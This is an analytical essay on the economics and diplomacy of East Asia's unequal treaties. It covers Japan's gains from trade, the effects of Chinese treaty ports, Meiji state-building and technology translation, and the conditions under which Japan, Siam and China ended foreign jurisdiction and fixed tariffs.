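Bernhofen and Brown apply this method to trade from the late 1860s to the mid-1870s, before imported technology had changed Japanese industry much. In 1971, J. Richard Huber had estimated that real income rose by as much as 65 per cent. He relied on large price changes in some important goods, but a big change in the price of silk does little for national income if silk is a small part of the economy. The newer method accounts for how much Japan traded.

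Bernhofen and Brown (2012) estimate that Japan would have lost an average of 6.3 to 7.7 per cent of its productive capacity if trade had stopped between 1865 and 1876. Trade was worth as much to Japan as having 5.5 per cent more female workers, 3.3 per cent more male workers and 3.9 per cent more farmland. The figure for women is probably highest because imported yarn and cloth replaced what women had spun and woven by hand.

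These estimates cover only the gain from trading goods Japan made cheaply for goods it made expensively. They leave out whatever Japan later gained from foreign machines and ideas. They also do not show who gained, and a silk farmer and a cotton spinner would have fared very differently.

Above all, an estimate of Japan's gains from trade does not measure gains from the treaties. The calculation does not depend on British consuls trying British subjects, and Japan could have sold the same silk with its own judges in charge, as it later did. Bernhofen and Brown mention the loss of tariff autonomy because it left Japan unable to soften the shock, which makes the experiment cleaner, but they do not measure how much that loss hurt Japan.

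The treaties deserve credit only for the timing of the gains. If the shogunate would otherwise have kept Japan closed for another twenty years, as its policy before 1853 suggests it wanted to, foreign pressure brought the gains forward. But foreign powers could have pressed Japan to open its ports without also making it give up jurisdiction over foreigners and control of its tariffs. Perry's treaty of 1854 opened ports without requiring either concession.

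### Treaty ports over two centuries

*The Legacies of Forced Freedom* (Jia 2014) follows Chinese treaty ports from the mid-eighteenth century to the present. It compares them with other prefectures (the districts below a province) on the coast or the Yangtze River, so that the places compared have similar geography. Prefectures grew faster in population after they became treaty ports, and the former ports also grew unusually fast after China reopened its economy in 1978.

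The second finding is hard to interpret. In the early 1980s the government gave foreign firms special treatment in fourteen coastal cities, and Keller and Shiue note that all fourteen were former treaty ports or near one, so some of the later growth may come from that policy. The ports may also have had good harbours and river connections that other towns on the same coast lacked. According to Keller and Shiue, Jia rules out Western colonial institutions as the reason the old ports are richer today.

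Opening also affected trade within China. Li, Dai and Zhuang (2019) find that growing exports tied Chinese markets more closely together and brought in more firms, especially near the coast. They used the locations of older Qing customs posts to isolate the effect of trade, because exports might have grown where markets already worked well. Like the Japanese studies, theirs is evidence about the effects of trade rather than foreign jurisdiction.

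### Interest rates, factories and secret societies

Keller and Shiue come closest to testing what foreign jurisdiction itself did, and they found effects hundreds of kilometres inland. Historians, one of whom compared the ports to a fly on an elephant, had often thought them too few to matter.

China has few comparable records of regional interest rates for the period, so researchers estimated the rates from grain prices. Suppose a merchant buys grain for 100 at harvest, spends 2 on storage and sells it six months later for 106. The remaining 4 is his return for tying up his money for half a year, or about 8 per cent a year. Where borrowing is expensive, the price has to rise faster between harvests to make storage worthwhile.

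They then compared how these rates changed, between 1821 and 1899, in prefectures that received a treaty port or a foreign consulate and in those that did not. Having either one lowered the interest rate by 2.4 percentage points, nearly a third of the average of about 7.4 per cent. The estimate is higher once they allow for effects on neighbouring areas:

| Location | Nearby treaty port | Nearby consulate |
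|---|---|---|
| Same prefecture | 3.2 points lower (with either) | 3.2 points lower (with either) |
| Up to 150 km away | 2.3 points lower | 1.4 points lower |
| 150–300 km away | 1.1 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| 300–450 km away | 0.8 points lower | No clear effect |

Prefectures with a port or consulate also had about 13 per cent more Chinese-owned modern firms. The number of these firms grew from almost nothing, and by 1899 all of China had only 356, in 65 prefectures.

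Keller and Shiue found little sign that foreigners had simply picked the most promising places for treaty ports. Before 1842, interest rates were similar in future treaty port areas and elsewhere, and between 1776 and 1820 the population of the future treaty port areas had grown more slowly.

The ports mattered more for new firms, and consulates seem to have mattered more for interest rates. Rates did not fall more where there were more foreign banks, so an inflow of foreign money is an unlikely cause. Rates fell furthest near consulates whose governments used their extraterritorial powers most fully. Keller and Shiue conclude that foreign courts made contracts safer. An earlier version of the paper calls its analysis of such causes "exploratory, not causal", which seems right, because consulates also brought police and gunboats.

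If they are correct, this is a real benefit of extraterritoriality, and it complicates the humiliation account. But the benefit may have come from the courts being reliable rather than foreign. Some of it was also a loss to the Chinese state, because many Chinese owners nominally leased their land to foreigners so that disputes over it would go to a Western court.

Keller and Shiue also found that secret societies, many of them hostile to the dynasty, staged about 50% more protests in places within 150 kilometres of a port or consulate, although such protests were rare to begin with. They take this as a sign that the Qing state was losing its ability to enforce its rules. The 2022 version of their paper called the West's influence positive, but the 2023 version, which adds the protests, calls it "neither all-favorable nor all-unfavorable".

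The method cannot estimate the total effect on China because it compares regions with one another. Interest rates across the country rose from about 6 per cent in the early years of the period to about 9.5 per cent in its last twenty. If defeats and indemnities weakened the government and made lending riskier everywhere, the comparison would not show that harm. The study also stops in 1899, before the Boxer indemnity, which was the largest.

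A better test of the treaties would use the ports that China opened on its own initiative from 1898. Foreigners could trade there too, but China kept more control over how the towns were run. If these ports did as well as the treaty ports, foreign control of the settlements probably added little. Keller and Shiue left the self-opened ports out of their analysis.

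## How Meiji Japan narrowed the capability gap

Japan was still a poor country when it ended its unequal treaties. Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025) estimate in *How did Japan catch-up with the West* that its income per head was 29.9 per cent of Britain's in 1874, 29.1 per cent in 1890 and 32.5 per cent in 1909. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, and Japan regained control of its tariffs in 1911. By then Japan had closed much of the gap in a few kinds of capability, although most Japanese were still far poorer than the British.

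### Measuring the gap

Most of the industrial, school and book figures below come from *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). The warship figures come from the historian Paul Kennedy.

| Capability | Measure for Japan | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Income per head as a share of Britain's | 30% (1874) | 33% (1909) |
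| Military | Warship tonnage as a share of Britain's | 6% (1890) | 23% (1910) |
| Industrial | Manufactured goods as a share of exports | About 25% (1868–83) | About 60% (from 1896) |
| Administrative | Boys enrolled in elementary school | 40% (1874) | 91% (1890) |
| Technical | Technical books in Japanese in the national library | 706 (1880) | 2,823 (1890) |

Japan had 41,000 tons of warships in 1890 and 496,000 in 1910. Most of the increase came after the treaty of 1894, and the indemnity China paid after losing its war with Japan helped fund it. Japan also needed to be strong only in its own waters, whereas Britain had a worldwide empire to defend.

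China's income per head fell from 72 per cent of Japan's in 1870 to 53 per cent in 1890 and 40 per cent in 1913, according to older estimates by the economist Angus Maddison quoted in Croaking Cassandra's *China and Japan* (2019). Broadberry and his co-authors have since raised the estimate of Japan's income per head in 1874 by a third. On that basis, China started at little more than half of Japan's level, and less of the gap between them opened after 1868. The revision also makes Japan in 1870 slightly richer than Portugal or Russia. Siam had about a sixth of Britain's income per head in 1913, and by 1938 it was poorer than every Asian colony except Burma and India.

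The fiscal gap between Japan and China was wider than the income gap. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per head as China. That ratio is probably too high, because Chinese provinces hid revenue from Beijing. According to Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, the Qing government's reported income rose from 105 million taels of silver in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, largely because provinces began declaring what they already collected. If the provinces hid a similar share in 1884, the true ratio was nearer four to one.

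Low taxes in China were partly a deliberate choice. Sng and Moriguchi suggest in *Asia's Little Divergence* that the emperor could not watch officials closely across so large a country. He kept taxes low and the government small so that officials had less opportunity to exploit taxpayers.

### One treasury and one army

Before 1868 Japan had no national treasury or army. The shogun governed about 15 per cent of the country directly, and some 260 lords ran the rest, each with his own taxes, soldiers and laws. Most of their domains were tiny. When Western fleets appeared, many coastal lords ran short of money because each had to buy his own cannon and rifles.

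In 1871 the new government abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures run by its own officials. It later converted the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, into government bonds. From 1876 prefectures had to send any surplus revenue to the finance ministry.

The land tax of 1873 supplied most of the money. Lords had taken a share of each year's rice harvest, but landowners now paid the central government 3 per cent of their land's assessed value in cash. The owner of a plot assessed at 100 yen owed 3 yen a year, whether the harvest was good or bad. This made the government's income predictable. Landowners kept the extra when they grew more rice, but bore the whole loss when the harvest failed.

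Conscription, introduced in 1873, made men of every class liable for military service. Peasants rose in 1873–74 against the land tax, the draft and the new schools. In some prefectures people believed that the government was drawing blood and sending it along the telegraph wires for foreigners to drink. The government crushed the revolts and often executed their leaders, but it also cut the land tax to 2.5 per cent in 1877 and reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880. In 1877 the new army defeated the last large samurai rebellion.

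### Schools and hired foreigners

Compulsory schooling began in 1872, but many parents at first kept their children at home. By 1890, 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls were enrolled. The curriculum set aside at least two-fifths of class time for scientific subjects. When the army tested conscripts in 1909, in all but one of the 47 prefectures more than 90 per cent could write a formal letter.

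Juhász and her co-authors infer that most young men could have read a technical book by the 1880s. This seems too early, because the conscripts of 1909 had gone to school around 1900, whereas fewer than 60% of boys were enrolled in 1879.

Japan had almost no teachers of its own for advanced subjects. A purchasing agent for the shogunate had recommended bringing home a foreign instructor, "a live machine", with each actual machine. The Meiji government hired about 2,400 foreigners, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years. They spent more than half of that time at schools and colleges or in the ministries building railways, telegraphs, waterworks and other networks.

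Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, headed the Imperial College of Engineering in Tokyo. Students there learned in English from British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and other businesses. Japanese graduates gradually replaced the foreigners, whose pay took about 2 per cent of all government spending in 1876 and two-thirds of the public works budget in 1879. Sending Japanese people to study abroad cost at most 0.2 per cent of government spending in the 1870s.

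### A vocabulary for machines

Few people could learn from a foreign instructor, and most could not read English. In 1870, books in English, French, German and Italian made up 84 per cent of all technical books in the 33 languages that Juhász and colleagues counted. Japanese had no words for much of what these books described.

The language barrier slowed the building of Japan's first cotton mill. Shimazu Nariakira, lord of the Satsuma domain, owned an English book that nobody around him could read. He sent it to Nagasaki, where translators spent a year putting it into Dutch, which his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu understood. It turned out to be about cotton spinning. The mill opened at Kagoshima in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu hired Ishikawa.

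After Perry's arrival, the shogunate had set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile dictionaries. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese readers already knew. Fukuzawa Yukichi, one of the best-known translators, rendered "telegraph" as *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". With a shared dictionary, translators would also choose the same word for the same machine.

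The institute printed only 200 copies of its first English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, but a larger printing followed in 1866 and a much fuller dictionary in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year before the 1860s to about 500 after 1866 and more than 1,000 after 1871. Publishers had little reason to pay for technical translations, because a rival could paraphrase them and sell the result. At least 74 per cent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. Japan had translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 it had translated 608.

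### Did the books make a difference?

If British technical knowledge was what Japanese industry lacked, a cotton spinner should have gained more from it than a charcoal burner. Juhász and colleagues tested this by comparing 460 English-language manuals, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere. An industry's score is the cosine of the angle between the patents' list, P, and the list for its manuals, M:

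score = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

Suppose only the words "spindle", "engine" and "hearth" mattered. If the patents contain them 3, 4 and 0 times, and the yarn manuals 4, 3 and 0 times, yarn scores (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A charcoal manual with counts of 0, 3 and 4 scores 12 / 25 = 0.48. The scores are much lower with the full vocabulary, where textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and charcoal and lead scored 0.01 or less.

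They then compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and 1905–10. When one Japanese industry scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher than another, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its estimated productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster.

The same difference in score was associated with export growth that was less than 1 percentage point a year faster in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and about 7 percentage points a year slower in other regions outside Japan.

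Japan resembled those regions from 1875 to 1880, when its exports grew more slowly in the high-scoring industries. The pattern had clearly reversed by 1895, well after the ports opened in 1859 and after the main reforms of the early 1870s. The result also holds without textiles, Japan's most successful industry.

This is strong evidence that Japan gained most in industries where British technology was most useful, but weaker evidence that translated books were the reason. Imported machines and engineers who had studied in English would have helped the same industries, and both also became more common in the 1880s. In the 1890s, cotton mills with a college-trained engineer were more productive than those without one, although successful mills could also more easily afford one.

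Translation alone was not enough. China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its sustained growth began only after 1976.

### Why similar threats had opposite effects

Western navies threatened both China and Japan, yet Japan centralised while the Qing court gave more power to its provinces. Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the two countries.

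In the model, a country is a line that enemies can attack at one end or both. A government chooses where to put its base and how much power to build there, and that power weakens with distance. Building power costs 10 plus one-tenth of the square of the amount, so a very strong government is disproportionately expensive. If two governments divide the country, each pays the fixed cost of 10 but has only one frontier to guard.

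In their numerical example Japan is 2 units long, China is 18, and each unit yields 10 in tax. Suppose that Japan faces threats of strength 5 at both ends, while China faces a threat of 20 from Inner Asia and one of 5 from the sea. Their formulas then give these costs of defence:

| | Tax revenue | Cost with one government | Cost with two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 16.7 | 22.3 |
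| China | 180 | 645 | 55 |

Japan can pay for its defence only if it is united, whereas China has to be divided, because a single Chinese government would need a power of about 80 at its base. Its power falls by 8 for every unit of distance, and both frontiers are about nine units away.

In the model, a government can carry out reforms such as land surveys and compulsory schooling only where its power reaches. A united Japan already has power over the whole country. In a divided China, neither government's power extends far inland, so these reforms need extra spending, and officials will disagree about whether they are worth the cost.

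Zuo Zongtang, a Chinese scholar who later became a leading provincial official, argued that coastal provinces should be able to fight the foreigners without drawing troops from the interior. The Qing court put two provincial governors-general in charge of coastal defence. But it had first let provinces raise their own armies and taxes mainly to defeat the Taiping rebels, not to resist Western navies.

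Koyama and his co-authors also suggest that states smaller than Japan, such as Korea and Vietnam, had too few resources to survive. But Siam had fewer people than Korea and stayed independent, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

### China's Self-Strengthening movement

China also tried to catch up. From the 1860s, in what historians call the Self-Strengthening movement, provincial officials built arsenals, shipyards, mines, telegraph lines and cotton mills, and founded naval academies and schools for translators. A review of Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence* rightly objects to his emphasis on a Japanese state that "wanted to develop Japan", because Chinese officials such as Li Hongzhang wanted development too.

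Li and his colleagues had much less control over money and policy than ministers in Tokyo. The Fuzhou shipyard depended on improvised local funding. In 1874 senior officials were still arguing over whether to defend the coast or the Inner Asian frontier first. Conservatives called reformers traitors, and the court quietly encouraged these attacks to keep powerful provincial officials in check. In 1877, amid local unrest, officials had China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line, torn up.

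The movement did produce modern weapons. In 1894 China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy, but it still lost, and China's southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war. The movement did not include tax reform, universal schooling or conscription. The Qing court attempted reforms on Japan's scale only after 1900, and the provincial assemblies it created helped overthrow it in 1911–12.

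### What made catching up possible

Japan's recovery depended on several conditions outside its control:

- Its people could copy the knowledge they needed. Countries typically adopted a new technology about 45 years after its invention, so Japan could still profit in the 1890s from British techniques of the 1840s.
- Foreigners were willing to sell and teach. Britain had restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but the Lancashire firm Platt Brothers supplied the Kagoshima mill, and translations of its catalogues later served as textbooks in Japanese mills. British shipyards built all six of the battleships with which Japan went to war against Russia in 1904.
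- Japan had a choice of suppliers. English speakers provided 59 per cent of the hired foreigners' working time, people from France and Belgium 17 per cent, and Germans 13 per cent. In the 1880s the army replaced its French instructors with German ones.
- It had time. Manufactured goods made up no more of its exports in 1883 than in 1868, and no foreign power invaded it while it waited for results.
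- Britain was improving slowly. Between 1891 and 1920 output per worker grew by 2.48 per cent a year in Japan and 0.46 per cent in Britain.

At those rates, a country that starts at 30 per cent of the leader's level catches up in about sixty years, but it never catches up if the leader grows just as fast. Broadberry and colleagues find that Japan fell from 41 per cent of American income per head in 1874 to 29 per cent in 1909 because the United States grew faster.

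Like Japan, China could buy foreign ships, hire foreign experts and choose among suppliers, and it had more than thirty years between the Second Opium War and its defeat by Japan. These conditions made catching up possible but not likely. Japan also had a government that could tax the whole country and enforce unpopular reforms.

The treaties helped Japan narrow the gap in some ways. Article X of Harris's 1858 treaty allowed Japan to buy warships and weapons in the United States and to hire scientists, officers and craftsmen there. The 1866 tariff convention confirmed that private merchants could also buy foreign ships. Most-favoured-nation clauses kept the ports open to every treaty power, which made it harder for one country to become Japan's only supplier.

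The fixed tariff made catching up harder to fund, because it left farmers to pay most of the cost of the new schools, army and instructors.

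## Which conditions ended the treaties

People often explain the end of Japan's unequal treaties by its growing strength. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Foreign powers could impose the treaties because the host states were weak.
2. The treaties lasted because the host states stayed weak.
3. Japan became strong.
4. Therefore strength freed Japan.

States signed the unequal treaties largely because they were weak. It is more doubtful that weakness also explains why the treaties lasted, since they could last for other reasons, such as foreign distrust of a state's courts or most-favoured-nation clauses that discouraged any one power from being the first to agree to revisions.

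### Strength

Britain signed its new treaty with Japan before Japan went to war with China. *Why Recognize?* (Hymans 2014), a study based on British archives, adds that Britain was then unsure whether Japan could stand up even to China. This timing contradicts a common account, given by the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, in which the Western powers agreed to renegotiate only after Japan had defeated China. The blog quotes the Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzo, who remarked in 1906 that the West had called Japan civilised "since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields".

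Military strength better explains the tariff treaty of 1911. By then Japan had beaten Russia, and its warship tonnage was nearly a quarter of Britain's. But Japan did not need to threaten anyone, because the 1894 treaty allowed either side to end it after twelve years.

Military strength is a weaker explanation for how Siam and China ended their treaties. Siam regained jurisdiction over foreigners though it was never strong enough to fight Britain or France, and China regained it in 1943, while Japan occupied most of its ports.

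Military power also does not explain which countries held the privileges. Kayaoglu points out that Belgium, Greece and Switzerland had them in the Ottoman Empire or China. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan killed twenty-six people, and a Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to planting it. An Ottoman court sentenced him to death, but Belgium insisted that only its consular court could try him, and the Ottoman government eventually released him.

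Belgium alone could not have forced the Ottoman Empire to do this. Kayaoglu asks why a great power would spend effort protecting a small competitor's privileges, and concludes that the powers shared an idea of what Western states were entitled to. A simpler explanation is that Britain and France had reason to worry that if the sultan could ignore Belgium's treaty, he might ignore theirs next.

### Courts and codes

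Kayaoglu (2007), in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, argues that Western states kept or gave up their courts in a host country depending on whether it had built a state-run legal system. Berchtold (2011), in *Schattenboxen*, a German review of Kayaoglu's later book, identifies three elements of such a system: written codes, state courts covering the whole country, and a hierarchy of higher and lower courts. These reforms clarified property rights and made trade cheaper. They also showed Western states that a government could take responsibility for its courts.

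Kayaoglu's main evidence is a comparison of Japan and China. Both dealt with much the same powers, and Britain had told both that it would give up its courts after legal reform. Japan replaced the separate laws of some 260 domains with one national system and recovered jurisdiction in 1899. China drafted codes too, but its military commanders ignored them. In *American Legal Imperialism* (2010), the conclusion to his book, Kayaoglu says the powers kept their courts because China failed in the 1920s to codify its laws and unify its legal authority. He attributes the end of those courts in 1943 to the Nationalists' reforms of the 1930s and a change of attitude in the United States.

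A weakness of this comparison is that Japan was ahead of China in much more than law. A government that can put judges in every district can usually also collect taxes there and pay for a navy, so comparing only these two countries cannot separate the effect of legal reform from that of strength. Siam is a useful third case because it was far weaker than Japan, yet under its treaties of 1907 and 1909, France and Britain gave up their right to take over cases, one area of law at a time, as each code came into force. This is probably the best evidence for Kayaoglu's theory, although Siam also ceded land in exchange.

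Hymans questions whether Japan itself fits Kayaoglu's theory. In March 1894 the Japanese admitted that their work on the legal codes was "in a backward state", but Britain signed four months later. Kayaoglu can reply that the treaty could not take effect until the codes were in operation. But Britain kept no right to examine the codes first and could not withdraw if they turned out to be bad. It accepted a promise of legal reform, which is less than his theory requires. The Dutch prime minister, Joan Roell, told a British diplomat in 1895 that he doubted the wisdom of such a "complete surrender".

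The theory also does not cover customs duties. The quality of Chinese judges mattered to a British merchant facing a lawsuit, but it had little to do with whether China could tax his cloth at 5 per cent or 25. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners twelve years before it regained control of its tariff, while China regained control of its tariff more than a decade before the main foreign courts there closed.

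Kayaoglu also uses the Western states' cooperation as evidence against explanations based on power. If they had used extraterritoriality to compete with one another, some of them should have offered to give it up to win the host state's favour. Instead, the British files on Japan are full of correspondence about how other powers would respond to Japanese demands. He finds that the Western states presented a united front at the conferences in Tokyo in 1882, Washington in 1921 and Lausanne in 1923.

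The powers were less united than he suggests. According to Hymans, France and Germany had long hinted at easier terms for Japan to win business away from Britain. Britain then negotiated the 1894 treaty in secret, and its announcement was an unwelcome surprise to both. The most-favoured-nation clauses also gave the powers a selfish reason to consult one another.

### The standard of civilisation

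Officials at the time usually described the test more broadly, as one of civilisation. The standard of civilisation was the nineteenth-century test, based on European law and government, of whether a state deserved full sovereign rights. Gerrit Gong reconstructed it in a 1984 book. Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, summarises his five requirements:

- The state protects life, dignity, property and freedom of trade and religion, especially for foreigners.
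- It has a reasonably efficient government and some capacity to defend itself.
- It follows international law and has courts and published laws that give justice to everyone.
- It maintains permanent diplomatic relations.
- It follows the accepted customs of "civilised" countries, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and the burning of widows.

Civilisation and strength are harder to treat as rival explanations for the end of the treaties because the standard of civilisation included some ability to fight. Prott also reports Gong's observation that the standard was circular, because European states took their own practices as the norm and judged other countries uncivilised for not following them.

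Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, doubts that a standard of civilisation existed. He finds that nineteenth-century lawyers constantly used the word "civilisation" but never agreed on what it required. James Lorimer thought a people had to absorb Christianity. Thomas Lawrence wrote that a state needed some civilisation but that it was "difficult to define the exact amount", and left each case to the powers concerned. Nor did lawyers agree on how a state joined international society. Lai concludes that diplomats admitted states through separate bargains, and that talk of civilisation disguised power politics.

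Britain had asked much less of the new Latin American states in the 1820s. Its foreign secretary, George Canning, set four questions for deciding whether to recognise them. These covered independence from Spain, military control, public support and the abolition of the slave trade, but not courts or legal codes.

The complaint that the powers kept changing their requirements is fair in China's case. The treaty of 1902 left its last condition undefined, and in 1926 the powers' commission added a requirement that generals stop interfering with judges. With Japan, Britain kept asking to see the country's legal codes first, but eventually relaxed this demand. In 1889 the diplomat Ernest Satow wrote privately that Britain should keep saying "Show us first your codes", as it had for twenty years. In 1894 Britain signed a revised treaty without having seen all the codes.

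A state could also turn a vague standard to its advantage by learning to argue from it. Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, argues that Japanese scholars adopted the European language of civilisation for their own purposes and soon used it to claim superiority over their neighbours. According to Lai, Japanese writers during the war of 1894–95 accused China of breaking almost every law of war and presented Japan as the law-abiding side. He thinks this helped Japan gain full membership of international society. The war came too late to explain the British treaty, but it may have helped Japan reach agreement with the powers that signed afterwards.

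Even so, the standard was more than a pretence. Satow had thought in the early 1880s that Japan was on course for full sovereignty, and he went to Siam as minister in 1885 willing to revise its treaty too. After studying Siam's courts, he decided that they were not ready. In an 1889 note, a Foreign Office official similarly distinguished Japan from China, which he thought would be unwilling to change its laws. These were private judgements, so the officials had little reason to invent them.

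### Why Britain signed in 1894

British officials' respect for Japan's reforms explains why they were willing to discuss giving up their courts there, but not why they agreed to do so in 1894. Hymans follows the historian Ian Nish in rejecting rivalry with Russia as the reason, although Britain and Japan did become allies in 1902. Nish found no evidence that either British party regarded Japan as a possible ally in 1894. Francis Bertie, who negotiated the treaty and in 1901 was the first British official to propose an exclusive alliance with Japan, came to value its friendship only after it had defeated China.

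British merchants did not demand the treaty either. The Foreign Office hid the talks from those in East Asia, who were furious about the result. Access to Japan's interior was valuable, but Japan had been offering it since 1882.

Nationalism in Japan had more effect. By 1893 it had given Japan some leverage, because protesters wanted the government to denounce the old treaties and Britain would have found it expensive to enforce them. In January 1894 Maurice de Bunsen, a diplomat who knew Japan well, warned that if Britain gave up on revision the Japanese might do "something rash, curable only by gunboats".

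This helped restart the talks without giving Japan control of them. The Foreign Office decided to proceed "in a leisurely manner". When the Japanese negotiator Aoki Shuzo threatened to tear up the old treaty, Foreign Secretary Lord Kimberley told him that civilised states respected treaties even when they disliked them. The historian Oishi Kazuo finds that Japan made nearly all the concessions from April on.

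Hymans's own explanation is warships. France had broken Britain's hold on the export market:

| Years | Warships exported by Britain (tons) | By France (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1879–86 | nearly 58,000 | 4,300 |
| 1887–94 | just under 50,000 | nearly 54,000 |
| 1895–1902 | 218,000 | 47,400 |

In February 1893 Japan's navy obtained money for two battleships at about £1 million each, a combined cost well over half of what Britain sold to Japan in an average year. William Kirkwood, a former crown advocate in the British court at Yokohama, warned the politician George Curzon that resentment over the *Chishima* lawsuit might lead Japan to order the ships from France.

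In December 1893 and January 1894, Japan invited selected British firms to bid on building ships, and in January the Foreign Office decided to restart the treaty talks. On 7 May, after a discouraging meeting with Bertie, Aoki urged Tokyo to speed up the orders. Two British yards had the contracts by early June, and Britain signed the treaty in July.

Hymans admits that he found no document linking Japan's orders for British ships to its treaty with Britain, and argues that British officials considered it improper to discuss such deals openly. He has firmer evidence for France, which secretly agreed in April 1896 to sign a treaty in return for ship orders from Japan. Japan ordered a cruiser and four torpedo boats from a French yard in June, and France signed the treaty in August.

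In 1890, three years before Japan could pay for the battleships, Britain had sent it a draft treaty that would have ended British courts in Japan after an interval. The battleship orders therefore cannot explain why Britain accepted the principle of giving up those courts. The timing does make some connection plausible, and the orders may explain why Britain hurried in the spring of 1894.

### Why Britain and the United States gave way in 1943

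Berchtold finds that China fits Kayaoglu's theory poorly. In 1943 China was fighting for survival, and Britain and the United States had strategic reasons for giving up their courts in China, as Kayaoglu concedes. Berchtold thinks the cases of Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China seem to have separate explanations.

American papers support him. In March 1942, *Memorandum by Mr. Walter A. Adams* (Adams 1942) advised the State Department to wait, arguing that the United States had more to lose than to gain by acting at once. Adams expected chaos in China after the war and feared that a concession would look overeager. His memorandum does not mention China's codes or judges. Stanley Hornbeck, a senior adviser, added that the United States might "have need for a card to play" later.

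The British agreed at first, concluding in April 1942 that the time was not favourable, according to a note published by the U.S. State Department.

Ma (2015), in *China, Japan, and the United States in World War II*, attributes the change of mind to competition with Japan. Washington wanted Chinese armies to keep Japanese forces busy while the Allies concentrated on Germany, and bases from which to bomb Japan. Japan was calling the war a struggle to free Asia from Western imperialism, and had promised in a treaty with the government it sponsored in Nanjing to give up its own courts in China. Soong May-ling, the wife of China's leader Chiang Kai-shek, attacked the foreign privileges in *The New York Times* in April 1942.

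By then the Allies also had little to lose by giving up the privileges, because their courts could not operate in ports that Japan held. Maxwell Hamilton, who headed the State Department's Far Eastern division, had seen this as a reason to wait, since giving up privileges they could not use would look weak.

Kayaoglu's theory still explains part of what happened in China. In June 1931, after the Nationalists had unified much of the country and begun enacting legal codes, Britain was ready to give up its courts everywhere except Shanghai and Tianjin. But boycotts and strikes had also pushed Britain towards the 1931 draft treaty, so legal reform was not the only cause. The war with Japan seems to have determined when the last privileges ended and to have removed the exceptions for the two cities.

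### Six cases compared

| Condition | Japan 1894 | Japan 1911 | Siam 1909–37 | China 1928–30 | China 1943 | Korea 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could resist the treaty powers by force | No | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| Western-style codes and courts | Partly | Yes | In stages | Partly | Partly | Under Japanese control |
| Agreed right to end the treaty | No | Yes | By 1936 | Disputed | No | No |
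| Something to trade | Access to the interior | Limits on its new duties | Land, in 1909 | End of inland taxes | Help in the war | Nothing Japan could not take |
| Protest that was costly to the powers | Some | No | No | Yes | No | Not enough |
| Rivalry between outside powers | Helped a little | Mixed effect | Helped | Little effect | Helped | No help by 1910 |
| What ended | Consular courts | Fixed duties | Both, in stages | Fixed duties | Consular courts | Korea's independence |

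Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Rivalry had a mixed effect in 1911 because Britain's alliance with Japan gave Britain a reason to settle and Japan a reason to keep its duties down. Competition between Britain and France led Siam to lose land but also discouraged either power from taking the whole country. Korea had lost any such protection by 1910.

Having something to offer in exchange is the only condition present in all five recoveries and absent in Korea. It was not enough by itself, since Japan offered access to its interior in the 1880s and still did not regain jurisdiction over foreigners. It is also the easiest condition to find in hindsight, because almost every agreement includes some exchange. Siam's last step depended more on its right to end its treaties by giving notice than on anything it offered.

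Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table contains only six cases. The cases also influenced one another, because the same few powers took part in most of them and each knew what it had already conceded elsewhere. Nobody can use the table to rank the causes or estimate how much each contributed.

Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. Siam recovered jurisdiction over foreigners without military strength, and China did so in 1943 without secure courts across its territory, so neither condition was necessary. Comparing one country at different times is also more informative than comparing different countries, because more stays the same. Between the 1931 draft and the treaties of 1943, China lost its capital and most of its ports, while the Allies' need for its help grew. The war therefore explains the timing of the final settlement better than Chinese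 strength does.

### Sixteen endings

Kayaoglu's list of the places where British extraterritoriality ended offers a wider view.

| How it ended | Places and dates |
|---|---|
| Occupation by another state | Algeria 1830, Tunisia 1881, Madagascar 1896, Samoa 1899, Congo 1908, Korea 1910 |
| Protectorate | Zanzibar 1890, Tonga 1890, Morocco 1912, Tripoli 1912, Egypt 1914 |
| Negotiation | Japan 1899, Turkey 1923, Iran 1928, Siam 1937, China 1943 |

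British courts usually closed when the country they operated in lost its independence. In Zanzibar, Tonga and Egypt, the new ruler was Britain. These cases fit both main theories, because the new rulers had legal systems that Britain accepted, as Kayaoglu would expect, and were stronger than the governments they replaced.

The way the treaties ended changed more sharply around 1914 than either theory predicts. Up to 1914, eleven of the twelve endings came through occupation or a protectorate; Japan was the only exception. All four endings after 1914 came through negotiation. By then foreign states had already taken over most of the weaker places on the list, and open annexation was becoming less acceptable after the First World War. The list covers only endings, so it cannot show how often a state met the powers' demands and still failed to regain jurisdiction over foreigners.

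A host state that stayed independent until the 1920s therefore had a much better chance of revising its treaties than it would have had in the 1890s. An army could help it avoid annexation while it waited for better terms, which is a different role for military strength from the one in the popular argument. Survival could also depend on relations among stronger powers. Siam lasted partly because Britain and France each preferred a weak neighbour to a shared border, while Korea came under Japanese rule after Japan had defeated the two powers that might have stopped it.

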